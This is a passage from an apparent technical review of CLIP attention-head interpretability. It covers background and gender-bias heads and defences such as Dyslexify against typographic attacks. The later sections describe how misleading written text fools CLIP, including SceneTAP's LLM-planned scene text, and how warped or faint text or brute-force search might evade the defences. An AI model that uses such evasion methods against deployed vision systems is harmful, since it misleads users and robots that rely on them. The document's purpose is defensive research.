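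LTC also improves classifiers trained with other methods to cope with the background. The researchers trained a small classifier on CLIP embeddings with Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to examples a model gets wrong. They applied LTC's edits only at test time. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.3% to 86.4% in ViT-B, from 81.6% to 89.6% in ViT-L and from 85.7% to 89.1% in ViT-H, so the edits correct some errors that remain after training.

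### Heads that encode the background and heads that link it to the bird

LTC removed only one head from ViT-L, L23.H14. Its descriptions include "An image with dogs", "Majestic soaring birds" and "Picture with boats", so someone looking for locations to find background heads would not have picked it.

The researchers think this is because two kinds of head are involved. Some heads encode the background itself, while others encode the association between a background and a type of bird, which misleads the classifier. To find the heads that encode the background, the researchers had CLIP classify the scene instead of the bird. In ViT-B, the largest contribution then came from L11.H6, whose descriptions include places such as the Namib Desert and Monaco. For the bird task, LTC had identified L10.H10, described by "Tranquil boating on a lake" and "Serene garden pond", as misleading.

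They then removed the heads that encode the background, which made CLIP much worse at naming the background. Removing the heads to which LTC attributed bird errors had a much smaller effect. Without those heads, CLIP could still match images to descriptions that name both the bird and the background, such as "A photo of a landbird on ocean", so it had retained most of its information about both.

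The margin may explain this. A head's contributions can change a lot with the scene and still add almost nothing to the margin between "waterbird" and "landbird" if they are nearly perpendicular to the direction separating the two classes. Another head may vary less but push towards "waterbird" whenever there is water. TextSpan would describe the first as a location head because it is based on variation, while LTC would select the second because it uses only the margin.

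This is a good reason to prefer LTC when an application needs to keep the background, such as when someone searches a photo library for ducks in forests. If only worst-group accuracy matters, the more precise target has no clear advantage, since removing all the hand-labelled location heads worked better in ViT-L.

Whether a head is harmful also depends on the task. In ViT-L, the main head for naming the scene in Waterbirds is the location head L22.H2. When the researchers ran LTC on photographs of people at work, the four class heads it found included L22.H2 and another location head, L23.H3, meaning that both help CLIP to recognise an occupation. This makes sense, because an office or a factory floor is useful evidence of somebody's job.

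### Real animals on unusual backgrounds

CounterAnimal tests the same weakness with real photographs. It covers 45 animal classes from ImageNet and divides the photos of each into an easy set with a common background, such as polar bears on snow, and a hard set with a rare one, such as polar bears on grass. In the LTC experiment, CLIP chose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Edit | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
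|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 66.1 | 72.7 |
| Remove hand-labelled background heads | 52.6 | 62.5 | 71.4 |
| LTC | 55.2 | 66.3 | 73.8 |

Removing the hand-labelled heads lowers accuracy in every model, by 3.6 points in ViT-L, although the same kind of edit had added 17.3 points on Waterbirds.

The researchers list these numbers as average accuracy, next to a column for the gap between the easy and hard photos. But accuracy and gap add up to the same total for every method, 81.9 in ViT-L and 87.4 in ViT-H. So they seem to have calculated each gap by subtracting the listed accuracy from a fixed number, probably the unedited model's accuracy on the easy photos. The accuracy column probably covers only the hard photos. If so, removing background heads made CLIP less accurate on the photos where the background misleads it. The gap column would also add no information, and readers couldn't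 use it to tell how the edits affected accuracy on the easy photos.

The number of classes may explain the reversal. Each Waterbirds image has only one wrong answer, and a mismatched background always favours it. With 1,000 classes, even an unusual background helps rule out hundreds of wrong answers. A polar bear on grass is still outdoors and on land, which counts against fish and kitchen appliances. The heads labelled as location heads may also carry some information about the animal that doesn't show in their top five descriptions.

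LTC compares two classes at a time, so it needed a workaround for this test. The researchers recorded which class CLIP most often confuses with each animal, such as the arctic fox with the polar bear. CLIP's first guess then determines which pair of classes LTC uses for strengthening. Accuracy rises by only 0.4, 0.2 and 1.1 points. The test has 5,926 photos, so the gain in ViT-L is about 12 more photos classified correctly. LTC is the only method in the comparison that doesn't reduce accuracy here, but switching to a larger CLIP would improve accuracy on real animals far more.

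### Gender and occupation

LTC also searches for heads that link gender to occupation. The images come from GenderBias-VL, which shows women and men in 177 occupations. For each image, CLIP has to choose between the person's occupation and one that the other gender dominates, for example between pilot and flight attendant. Bias is the difference in accuracy between images of women and images of men. The unedited models were most biased on male-dominated occupations, such as lawyer, chief executive and security guard.

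The table gives the bias in percentage points for the ten occupations where each unedited model was most biased. Lower is better.

| Edit | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 54.7 | 67.7 |
| Remove hand-labelled gender heads | 42.2 | 42.7 | 57.8 |
| LTC, removal only | 43.9 | 43.7 | 59.5 |
| LTC, strengthening only | 18.2 | 24.8 | 30.3 |
| LTC, both | 10.0 | 18.0 | 27.4 |
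| Both, on random heads | 30.5 | 35.3 | 33.4 |

LTC reduces the bias by more than half in all three models, and again most of the reduction comes from strengthening. Surprisingly, editing random heads (last row) reduces the bias more than removing the heads that LTC found, and in ViT-H it achieves about 85% of LTC's full reduction.

Part of the reason may be that the ten occupations were chosen because the unedited model had its largest gaps there, and almost any disturbance to a model will tend to shrink its most extreme errors. The results for all occupations support this. Random edits leave the average bias of ViT-H almost unchanged (15.2 before, 15.0 after) and increase that of ViT-L from 12.9 to 14.6. The average is therefore a fairer measure of LTC than the top ten. LTC reduces it by about a third in ViT-H, to 10.1, and by about a quarter in ViT-L, to 9.8. Removing the hand-labelled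 heads does nearly as well in ViT-L, reducing the average to 10.2.

A smaller gap between women and men can also come from lower accuracy for the group that did better. The main results list bias and skew but not accuracy, so they don't show whether this happened.

For gender, but not for backgrounds, LTC selected heads that a person would also have chosen. In ViT-L, it selected L23.H4, whose descriptions include "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man". The researchers saw no separation between heads that encode gender and heads that link gender to an occupation. They suggest that gender takes up less of the image than a background does.

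### Gender in searches for faces

The researchers used FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by gender, age and race, to test whether an edit carries over to another task. They searched it with ten prompts of the form "A photo of a [concept] person", with concepts such as "smart", "evil" and "criminal". They removed the gender heads already found with GenderBias-VL but did not strengthen any classes, because this task has no correct ones.

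The measure was MaxSkew, which compares the share of the most over-represented gender among the top results with the share it should have. Zero means balance. Over the top 1,000 results, removing the heads reduced the skew from 31.3 to 16.8 in ViT-B, from 30.1 to 26.2 in ViT-L and from 13.3 to 12.0 in ViT-H. Hand-labelled removal gave identical figures in ViT-B and ViT-L, presumably because both methods chose the same heads. LTC's advantage here is that no one has to read the descriptions. In ViT-L, adjusting the text vectors did better than either method, with a skew of 21.4.

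Madasu and colleagues also measured skew on FairFace, but they chose heads by how consistent their descriptions are rather than by their content. In the ViT-L trained on LAION-2B, they silenced all 21 heads whose five descriptions fit a single concept. With prompts for 104 occupations, gender skew in the top 900 results fell from 43.0 to 39.2 and race skew from 61.9 to 55.6. But accuracy on Country-211, where the model has to identify the country where a photo was taken, fell from 26.4% to 16.4%.

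They conclude that the most consistent heads are also the main source of social bias. The evidence for this is weak because they measured how removing random heads affects accuracy, but not how it affects skew. L23.H4, labeled "People", is one of the 21 heads and could account for much of the drop in gender skew on its own. In OpenAI's ViT-L, race skew rose slightly when they silenced the consistent heads.

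### Four gender heads on FACET

Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, scored heads for gender and age without using labelled images. They studied the ViT-L-14 trained on LAION-2B, using FACET, a benchmark of photographs labelled by the person's occupation, apparent gender and age group. After they dropped ten classes that attracted wrong predictions, such as "student" and "patient", 25,416 images in 42 occupations remained. CLIP classified 64.30% of them correctly.

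Their labels come from text. For each concept, they averaged the text vectors of five phrases to get a prototype. For "female", the phrases were "Female person", "Woman", "Feminine face", "Female individual" and "She". They made prototypes for three genders, three age groups and every occupation.

For each head and occupation, they averaged the head's contributions over all photos of that occupation and measured the cosine similarity between this average and each prototype. A head became a suspect if it passed two thresholds for at least one occupation:

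|similarity to closest demographic prototype| − |similarity to second-closest| > τ_gap

|similarity to the occupation's prototype| > τ_occ

The first threshold excludes heads that respond about equally to several demographic groups. The second excludes heads with almost no connection to the occupation.

The automatic method selected four gender heads: L21.H2, L21.H10, L22.H14 and L23.H4. L21.H2 is an obvious choice because its descriptions start with "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man". L22.H14 is less obvious, since its descriptions in the lists that Gandelsman and colleagues published for a ViT-L trained on the same data are "A silver color", "Play of light and shadow" and "Image with a white color". Selecting heads by this score can lead to such mistakes because the score uses the average for an occupation, which doesn't show whether a head's output differs between women and men.

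To measure bias, Yasser and colleagues tested whether CLIP's predictions for an occupation depend on gender. They used Cramér's V, which for two genders is

V = √(χ² / N)

where N is the number of images and χ² measures how far the predictions for women and men depart from a common distribution. V is 0 if both genders get the same mix of predictions and 1 if gender determines the prediction completely. They averaged it over the occupations with statistically significant bias, which were 19 of the 42 for gender. The test leaves out people labelled as non-binary, because FACET has only 55 photos of them in these classes.

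| Edit | Accuracy | Cramér's V for gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.30% | 0.381 |
| Remove the four gender heads | 64.72% | 0.362 |
| Remove four random heads, average of ten draws | 64.16% ± 0.27 | 0.381 ± 0.002 |

Removing the four heads reduces V by 0.019, or 5%, and raises accuracy by 0.42 percentage points, which is about 107 images. The control is better than the one in the original Waterbirds experiment. Each random draw took two heads from layer 21, one from layer 22 and one from layer 23, matching the real set, so the random heads had a similar chance to affect the embedding. The researchers also reported the average and spread of the draws instead of the best one. The reduction in V is more than nine times the standard deviation of the random draws, so removing just any four late heads would not have the same effect.

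But the comparison with the random sets isn't entirely fair, because the researchers tuned the thresholds on the same images that they used for the final figures. They tried 2,400 combinations of τ_gap and τ_occ, removed the heads that each one selected, and kept the combination with the lowest V that didn't reduce accuracy. They did no such search for the random sets. They acknowledge the risk of circularity and point out that they tuned only two thresholds rather than choosing heads directly. The 0.42-point rise in accuracy is still somewhat doubtful, because the search ruled out any combination that reduced accuracy.

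The finding about L23.H4 is much more reliable. LTC had identified the same head using different images, a different measure and a search based on errors. L23.H4 also accounts for most of the effect. In photos of doctors, removing it alone lowers V from 0.399 to 0.237, while removing all four heads lowers V to 0.212. Removing L22.H14, the apparent colour head, raises V by 0.003.

### Where the corrected predictions go

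For the photos of doctors, the table gives the percentage of each group that CLIP classified as a doctor or a nurse before and after removing the four heads.

| Photos of doctors | Classified as doctor | Classified as nurse |
|---|---|---|
| 180 men | 37.2 → 38.3 | 39.4 → 36.7 |
| 179 women | 13.4 → 29.6 | 78.2 → 55.3 |

The edit helps female doctors most. Most of those CLIP no longer labels as nurses are now correctly labeled as doctors, but the edited model still mislabels more than half of female doctors as nurses. It also labels more nurses as doctors. Accuracy on photos of nurses falls by 5.4 points, because CLIP had relied on gender to classify some of them correctly.

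For craftsmen, the edit nearly closes the gender gap but hardly changes the total number of correct answers. CLIP recognises 41.1% of the women after the edit, up from 31.6%, but only 38.6% of the men, down from 41.5%. Since the class has 158 women and 598 men, CLIP gets about 15 more photos of women right and about 17 fewer photos of men.

Ablation reduces the bias for 11 of the 19 occupations with significant gender bias, increases it for seven and leaves one unchanged. Yasser and colleagues conclude that ablation is useful for diagnosis but not for debiasing a model, because it can move the bias from one class to another or reverse its direction. Removing background heads had a similar drawback on Waterbirds.

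Part of the problem is that ablating a head removes everything it contributes, including what is unrelated to gender. *Debiasing CLIP with Neural Interventions* (2026) describes replacing the output of demographic heads with a fixed demographic prototype instead of setting it to zero. In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) look for individual neurons, rather than whole heads, that respond to social attributes.

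### Weak results for age

The same procedure had much less effect on age bias. Only seven occupations showed significant age bias initially. The search returned three heads, L21.H5, L22.H4 and L23.H4, and removing them lowered V for age from 0.224 to 0.222. Removing random heads instead raised it to 0.226.

Guards had the largest gap. CLIP recognised 89.3% of the young ones and 44.8% of the older ones. Removing the three heads changed neither figure by more than a point, and V for the class rose slightly, from 0.238 to 0.247. Small changes mean little here because FACET has only 29 photos of older guards, so each photo accounts for 3.4 points of that group's figure.

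Yasser and colleagues suggest that CLIP spreads age over many heads, but they leave open whether their scoring fails for age. The scoring is suspect for two reasons. The phrases for middle age include "Adult" and "Grown-up", which also fit older people, so the prototypes may be too similar to pass the first threshold. The search for age heads also seems to have found a gender head again, since its list includes L23.H4 and removing the three heads on that list reduced V for gender by 0.015, far more than it reduced V for age.

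### What it means when removing a head changes nothing

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026), a study of chest X-rays, shows why a weak result like the one for age is hard to interpret. It examines a head that attends to the text hospitals stamp on X-ray images. A classifier that uses this text could learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease.

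The model was a ViT-Base/16 trained on ImageNet, not CLIP. It has no text encoder, so the researchers identified the head from its attention instead of text descriptions. L8.H10 stood out from the other 143 heads. On one X-ray, it put 34.6% of its attention on a single patch with text in the top left corner. In 123 of 200 X-rays, it attended to that corner more than twice as much as to the centre. When the researchers painted over the corner with realistic tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average in these 123 images and didn't change in the other 77.

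They then removed the head from an existing version of the model fine-tuned to diagnose X-rays. This changed the predicted label for 10 of the 200 images, about as often in images where the head attends to the corner (4.9%) as in the others (5.2%). The reported p-value of 0.340 is for the difference between these two rates, so it doesn't show that the head has no effect on the output. Removing the head from a second fine-tuned classifier changed the prediction for only one image.

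Muhumuza and Kalenzi attribute the result to redundancy: other heads carry the same information and compensate for the loss. To test this, they also removed L7.H2 and L9.H3. Labels then changed in 10% of images, again with no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.532). They take this as proof that the signal is strong but spread over many more heads.

The second experiment doesn't establish that. L7.H2 and L9.H3 were chosen because their attention is unusually focused, but neither puts more than about 9% of its attention on any one patch, which is less than some unfocused heads do. If these two heads don't read the text, removing them doesn't test for redundancy.

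There are several other explanations for the null result:

- The head may attend to the text without passing on anything that the classifier uses.
- Later layers may compensate for the missing head, as they did when Gandelsman's team ablated neurons in CLIP.
- The test may be too small. It compares six changed labels in one group with four in the other, so only a very large difference would have been visible.
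- The text may not matter for these diagnoses. A hospital's stamp is a useful shortcut only if it went with certain diseases in the classifier's training data.

The researchers could have distinguished some of these by checking whether painting over the text changes the diagnosis, but they used the painted images only to measure attention. If the diagnosis doesn't depend on the text, there is no bias for the ablation to remove. If it does, they could then test whether removing L8.H10 makes the diagnosis less sensitive to the text.

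## Silencing the heads that read text in images

The X-ray experiment left open whether text in an image affected the model's answers, but in CLIP it does. When someone puts a handwritten "iPod" note on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as an iPod, according to The Decoder's article on OpenAI's research. OpenAI named this a typographic attack in 2021 and noted that it requires only pen and paper.

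Misleading text in an image can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) added wrong class names to the images of ten standard datasets, and the average accuracy of a ViT-B-32 fell from 61.6% to 34.6%. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, cites a test of 99 vision-language models on photographs of real attacks, in which accuracy fell by an average of 26%.

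TextSpan had already found a head in ViT-L (L22.H8) whose descriptions are about letters. Later researchers searched for such heads systematically and silenced them.

### Why CLIP learns to read

CLIP's training rewards any feature that helps match an image to its caption. If a photo shows a book cover and the caption includes the title, the model can match them by reading the title, without recognising that the object is a book.

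Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how common this is in LAION-2B, the training data for the OpenCLIP models in this section. They ran text recognition on nearly two billion images and found text in 54.6% of them. In about 61% of those, the caption shares at least one word with the text in the image.

They also trained small CLIP models on different selections of this data. With 12 million images, a ViT-B reached 37.0% on ImageNet when none of the images contained text, 31.4% with a random selection and 12.9% when all of them contained text. Accuracy seems to fall because the captions repeat the text in the images. In a smaller experiment with three million images, a model trained only on images with text did as well as one trained on random data when no caption repeated any of that text.

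LAION's creators used OpenAI's CLIP to discard image-caption pairs with low similarity. Since that model recognises written words, the filter favoured images whose captions repeat their text. This may be why OpenCLIP responds more strongly to written words than OpenAI's model does. Lin and colleagues trained another CLIP on 107 million images without detected text, and it responded to words about half as strongly as OpenAI's. It scored 52.6% on ImageNet, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model, but it was trained on far less data. Silencing heads in an existing model achieves a similar result and takes much less computation than training a new one.

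### How Dyslexify finds the heads

Hufe and colleagues first looked for the layers in which the class token gains information about the written word. They wrote a wrong class name at a random place on each image of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. For each layer, they trained two linear classifiers (probes) on the class token's state alone, one to identify the object and the other to identify the word.

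The object probe's accuracy rises gradually through the network. The word probe's accuracy stays low in the early layers, climbs steeply in the second half and ends above 99% in all five models. Attention blocks raise the accuracy of both probes, while MLPs tend to lower it, so the researchers searched only among attention heads.

They ranked the heads by a typographic attention score. For this they took 10,000 photographs with little text of their own and added words at the bottom, in the two lowest rows of patches:

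score of a head = Σ over images of (class token's attention to text patches / class token's attention to all patches)

A few heads score more than two standard deviations above the mean, all of them in the second half of the network. The score has a weakness, because the text is always in the same place. A head that attends to the bottom of every picture would also score well, whether or not there is text. The next stage guards against this by testing what each head does:

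1. Take the head with the highest score that hasn't had its turn, and silence it together with the heads already chosen.
2. If accuracy on the attacked images doesn't rise, skip the head. Stop after ten skips in a row.
3. If accuracy on clean images is now at least one percentage point below the original model's, stop. Otherwise keep the head and continue.

Dyslexify sets a head's output to the class token to zero while the model runs, so silencing a head can help even if the head has little direct effect. L6.H5 is probably one such head, since it has the highest score in ViT-B but comes before the last four layers.

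### Gains and clean accuracy

The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after silencing. RTA-100 (about 1,000 images), Disentangling (about 180) and PAINT (about 110) consist wholly or mainly of photographs of objects with misleading notes.

| Model | Heads silenced | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100 with words | ImageNet-100, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 56.3 → 68.3 | 53.9 → 85.0 | 58.2 → 72.7 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 74.4 → 75.0 |
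| ViT-L | 29 | 54.4 → 71.0 | 50.6 → 60.6 | 61.8 → 76.4 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 79.8 → 79.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 | 53.1 → 68.3 | 45.6 → 72.2 | 49.1 → 70.9 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 83.7 → 83.4 |
| ViT-g | 29 | 50.0 → 62.0 | 57.8 → 67.2 | 55.5 → 71.8 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 83.2 → 82.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.0 → 72.9 | 48.3 → 68.3 | 47.3 → 69.1 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 85.1 → 84.7 |

Every model improves on every attack set, by 9 to 31 points. The photographs are the best evidence, because the search used computer-printed words on ImageNet-100 and could have picked heads that only handle that kind of text. Accuracy on clean images falls slightly. The largest drops are in ViT-L, which loses 1.7 points on a test of aircraft types and 1.2 on a test of dishes.

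Hufe and colleagues report silencing at most 10.1% of a model's heads, 29 of 288 in ViT-L. But ViT-L has 384 heads. The totals for the four larger models match 12 heads per layer, as in ViT-B, although these models have 16. With the correct totals, the largest share is 7.6%. The error could be only in the table, or the search could have left out a quarter of the heads in the larger models.

The researchers also tested the role of the chosen heads without switching them off. They set the share of attention that the class token pays to itself to a value α, and rescaled its attention to the patches to add up to 1 − α:

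new attention = [α, patch attention · (1 − α) / sum of patch attention]

As α rose from 0 to 1, typographic attacks became steadily less effective, which is good evidence that the heads carry the word from the patches to the class token. L6.H5 seems to make a similar adjustment without intervention. It attends more to the patches when an image contains text and more to the class token otherwise. The original ImageNet-100 images that drew unusually high patch attention contained watermarks or copyright tags.

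The same procedure worked on a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions. On one test set, misleading labels written on the images reduced accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and silencing the heads that read text raised it to 81.4%.

### Defences that don't use heads

Azuma and Matsui change the prompt instead of the image encoder. They train a single new word vector to go in front of the class name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog", so that the text embedding matches pictures of dogs better than pictures of the word "dog". In ViT-L, this Defense-Prefix reaches 82.8% on Disentangling, compared with 60.6% for Dyslexify, but Dyslexify does better on RTA-100 (71.0% against 62.2%) and PAINT (76.4% against 71.8%).

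At a reviewer's suggestion, Hufe and colleagues also tested a cruder defence, which runs a text detector on each image and blurs whatever it finds. On ImageNet-100 with printed words, blurring beat Dyslexify in all five models, by 1.7 points in ViT-B and 10.8 in ViT-g, and changed clean accuracy by no more than 0.3 points. They object that the detector has to run on every image, while Dyslexify edits the model once, and that blurring doesn't explain how CLIP works. Both objections are fair, but someone who only wants protection from printed words doesn't need to know which heads read them. The researchers didn't report how well blurring works on the photographs of notes, where the detector may miss more of the text.

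### One dictionary per head

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues objected that attention weights show which patches a head attends to but not what it copies from them, so a head that attends strongly to a patch with text may pass on something else. Dyslexify's search also needs labelled images.

Their alternative describes each head's output with a sparse dictionary, a large learned list of features of which only a few are active for any input. They train it on unlabelled ImageNet images, for the last 20% of a model's layers. Each head has its own encoder, so no feature can mix the outputs of several heads. A shared decoder predicts the whole attention block's output from the active features.

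They score the features in two ways and average the scores for each head.

The Clarity Score is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the images that most activate a feature. A "Siamese cat" feature scores high because the images that activate it look alike. A feature for text responds to product labels, watermarks and posters, which have little else in common, so its score is low. The method selects heads that score at least one standard deviation below their layer's mean.

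The other score, normalised text attribution, uses images with words added along one edge. It measures how much more attention to a patch would strengthen a feature:

attribution of patch j = a(j) · (g(j) − b)

Here a(j) is the class token's attention to patch j, and g(j) is the strength of the feature in the patch's value vector, which holds the information the head can copy from that patch. b is the attention-weighted average of g over all tokens. Suppose a text patch gets 10% of the attention, its g is 3 and b is 1. Its attribution is 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.2. If g were 1, the attribution would be zero regardless of the patch's attention, but Dyslexify's score would still count that attention. The researchers set negative attributions to zero, average the attributions separately over the text patches and the other patches, and divide the text average by the sum of the two averages.

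For the selected heads, α is set to 1, so the class token attends only to itself. The table gives percentages averaged over the same five sizes of OpenCLIP. The last column covers a new set of ImageNet-100 pictures to which an image-editing model added text such as neon signs, billboards and speech balloons.

| Defence | Clean | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | AI-edited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
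| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Clarity Score, gated | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
| Text attribution, gated | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 |

On RTA-100, text attribution beats Dyslexify by 4.7 points. The lead shrinks to 2.3 points against the results Hufe and colleagues reported, which average 68.5%. It also comes entirely from the three largest models. In ViT-B the two methods are within a point of each other, and in ViT-L Dyslexify is ahead. If Dyslexify's search did overlook some heads, that might partly explain the lead. A search limited to heads 0 to 11 would miss L23.H13 in ViT-L and L29.H14 in ViT-H, two heads with especially strong text features.

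The columns for Disentangling and PAINT are less reliable because the rows seem to cover different images. The percentages for the two older defences are consistent with test sets of 180 and 103 images, but those for the new method are consistent only with 160 and 110.

As a control, Liu and colleagues silenced 20 random sets of late heads in each model, each set the same size as the one chosen by the Clarity Score. The average change in accuracy on images with added text ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, depending on the model. Silencing the heads chosen by the Clarity Score gave higher accuracy than the best of the 20 random sets in every model, although only by 0.2 points in ViT-bigG. Silencing random heads also reduced clean accuracy by 4 to 12 points on average, so CLIP relies unusually little on the heads that read text for other things.

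### Whether the dictionary is necessary

The researchers silenced each late head individually and compared the effects with each method's ranking of the heads. For text attribution, giving each head its own dictionary didn't improve the ranking. Sharing one dictionary among all the heads in a layer worked about as well, and scoring the heads without a dictionary worked better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 instead of 0.57 in ViT-B and 0.40 instead of 0.35 in ViT-H.

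The Clarity Score, however, needs a separate dictionary for each head. With a shared dictionary, its correlation drops from 0.71 to 0.49 in ViT-B and from 0.40 to 0.12 in ViT-H. It is the only score that works without adding text to any image, but it requires ordinary, varied images. When the researchers added words from a list of only five, the correlation in ViT-B dropped from 0.61 to 0.17, in tests that used fewer images. CLIP reads the words and gives pictures with the same word similar embeddings, so a text feature looks as coherent as a feature for cats.

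In July, the same group had already shown that text attribution doesn't need a dictionary. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) replace the learned features with random directions. For each head, they draw 16 random vectors per dimension of the head's output, compute the attribution along each, and average the results. They then select the heads whose average attribution is more than about one standard deviation above their layer's mean, and shift the attention as before. The search uses 1,280 unlabelled images with added text and takes less than a minute per model on one GPU.

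They explain the method as a lottery, in which some random vectors happen to line up with the concept of text. There may be a simpler explanation, since the score averages over all the vectors instead of selecting the ones that line up. Averaged over many random vectors, a patch's positive attribution is proportional to its attention weight times the distance between its value vector and the head's output. This holds only roughly for the final score, which takes a ratio before averaging, but it suggests that the method mostly measures attention, corrected for whether the patch contributes anything distinctive.

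The two papers have different baselines on some test sets, so the table compares average gains in percentage points instead of accuracy.

| Method | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | AI-edited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions (July) | 16.5 | 27.3 | 20.0 | 19.3 |
| Dictionary, text attribution (November) | 15.7 | 30.1 | 16.5 | 18.9 |

The July method lowers clean accuracy by 0.5 points, from 81.5% to 81.0%, and the November method lowers it by 0.4 points. On this evidence, training a dictionary adds little to the defence, though its features make it easier to see what a head responds to.

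The July paper also shows that a few heads produce much of the effect. In ViT-H, silencing 15 heads raises accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 76.3%, and silencing only the top four raises it to 66.5%. However, many attacks still succeed. Averaged over the five models, silencing reduces the share of RTA-100 images that CLIP classifies as the written word from 38% to 17%.

### A gate that acts only on some images

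All these edits silence the same heads for every image, including images without text. Liu and colleagues added a gate that decides for each image and head. It uses the length of the vector that the head adds to the class token. They measure the mean μ and standard deviation σ of this length on clean images, and silence the head only if

(length − μ) / σ > θ

They choose the threshold θ for each model on half of the AI-edited images. θ ranges from 0.25 to 1.5 standard deviations, so the gate often acts on ordinary outputs.

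With the Clarity Score, the gate reduces the average loss of clean accuracy from 1.0 to 0.2 points, but it also lowers accuracy on RTA-100 from 69.9% to 67.7%. Most of the benefit comes from ViT-bigG, where the gate reduces the loss from 3.3 points to 0.4. With text attribution, the ungated edit had barely lowered clean accuracy. The gate raises it by 0.1 points and lowers accuracy on RTA-100 by 1.4, which is not worthwhile unless attacks are very rare.

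### Why this works better than removing backgrounds

Text is much easier to isolate than a background. A researcher can add a word to any photograph and know exactly which patches contain it, so a program can score every head without anyone reading descriptions or labelling birds. A background fills most of the image, and its patches also hold information about the animal.

CLIP also rarely needs text to recognise objects. Removing background heads made it worse at recognising real animals, but losing the ability to read does little harm on ImageNet, where most photographs contain no text that names the object. Accuracy could fall more on packaged food or shop fronts, where the text is often the best clue.

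The type of edit may also matter. The background experiments changed only the final sum, whereas these defences act while the model runs, so they also stop later layers from using the word. None of the papers tries both edits on the same text-reading heads, so it isn't clear how much the type of edit matters.

How a method finds these heads affects how much credit the decomposition deserves. Splitting the embedding into head contributions revealed that some late heads respond to letters. Dyslexify and its successors find their heads from attention and value vectors inside the network, so they don't need the sum of head contributions. They still depend on treating heads as separate units that can be switched off one by one.

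### Lost reading and untested attacks

A model edited to ignore misleading text also gets worse at reading useful text. Hufe and colleagues measured this on IIIT5K, a set of word images, by having CLIP pick the right word for each image from a list. With the shorter lists, Dyslexify reduced accuracy from 55.5% to 25.0% in ViT-B and from 65.8% to 35.5% in ViT-L. Across all models and list lengths, the loss was between 8 and 30 points. They advise against using the edited models wherever reading matters. Liu and colleagues didn't measure this loss for their method, but their gate is unlikely to prevent it, because a street sign and an attack would both make the heads respond strongly.

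The heads seem to respond to the look of writing more than to its meaning. In ViT-B, scrambled letters gave almost the same ranking of heads as real words, with a correlation of 0.98. Changing the wording or font therefore probably wouldn't defeat the defence. Liu and colleagues list heavily warped text, very faint text and handwriting as things that might, along with attacks that work through heads they didn't select. The tests on photographs of notes probably already include some handwriting.

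Hufe's team argue that nobody can optimise an attack against Dyslexify directly, because written text gives no gradient to follow. But an attacker could try many words, sizes and positions without using gradients. *Not What You Asked For* describes an attack called SceneTAP, in which a language model plans text that suits the scene and puts it where it is most likely to mislead. None of the three defence papers reports a test against SceneTAP.

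Protecting CLIP's class token may also do little for chatbots that accept images, because many use the patch tokens, which Dyslexify leaves unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore set the selected heads' output to zero for all tokens in the image encoders of three families of such models. Accuracy on questions about attacked images rose by about one to two points in most tests of Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, and hardly changed in InternVL3.5. In Gemma 3 12B, zeroing one random set of heads worked equally well on the easy and medium questions. On the hard ones, zeroing the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers out of 3,166.

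## Searching images with selected heads

All the edits so far remove some heads and keep the rest. An image search can instead compare pictures using only one head's contribution to the embedding. This could be useful because CLIP's whole embedding mostly reflects the main subject. *FocalLens* (2025), a paper on embeddings that follow an instruction, gives an example that searches with a picture of a goose on a grassy field. CLIP's closest matches all showed geese on water, which didn't help with finding similar backgrounds.

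### Comparing two images through one head

Gandelsman and colleagues measure the similarity of two images, A and B, under a head h by an inner product:

similarity under h = ⟨contribution of h to A, contribution of h to B⟩

The search compares a selected head's contribution to the query image with its contribution to every image in the collection, and returns the images with the highest similarity. A colour head should return images with similar colours, and a counting head should return images with the same number of objects.

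Suppose the query shows two red apples. The colour head contributes (3, 0) to images of red things and (0, 3) to images of anything else. Under this head, the query's similarity to a red car is 3 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 9, and its similarity to blue cups is 3 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 0. The table gives invented similarities to the query under three heads.

| Image | Colour head | Counting head | Object head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
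| One red car | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Two blue cups | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| One green apple | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The nearest neighbour is the car under the colour head, the cups under the counting head and the green apple under the object head. The apple also has the highest sum, because the object head makes the largest contributions.

In a real CLIP model, the similarity between two whole image embeddings is the sum of the similarities under each head plus cross terms, such as the inner product of the colour head's contribution to one image with the object head's contribution to the other. Because of these cross terms, image similarities can't be split into one part per head the way classification scores can.

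The formula has another weakness. A head's contribution to an image is its average contribution m plus a deviation d, so the similarity splits into three parts:

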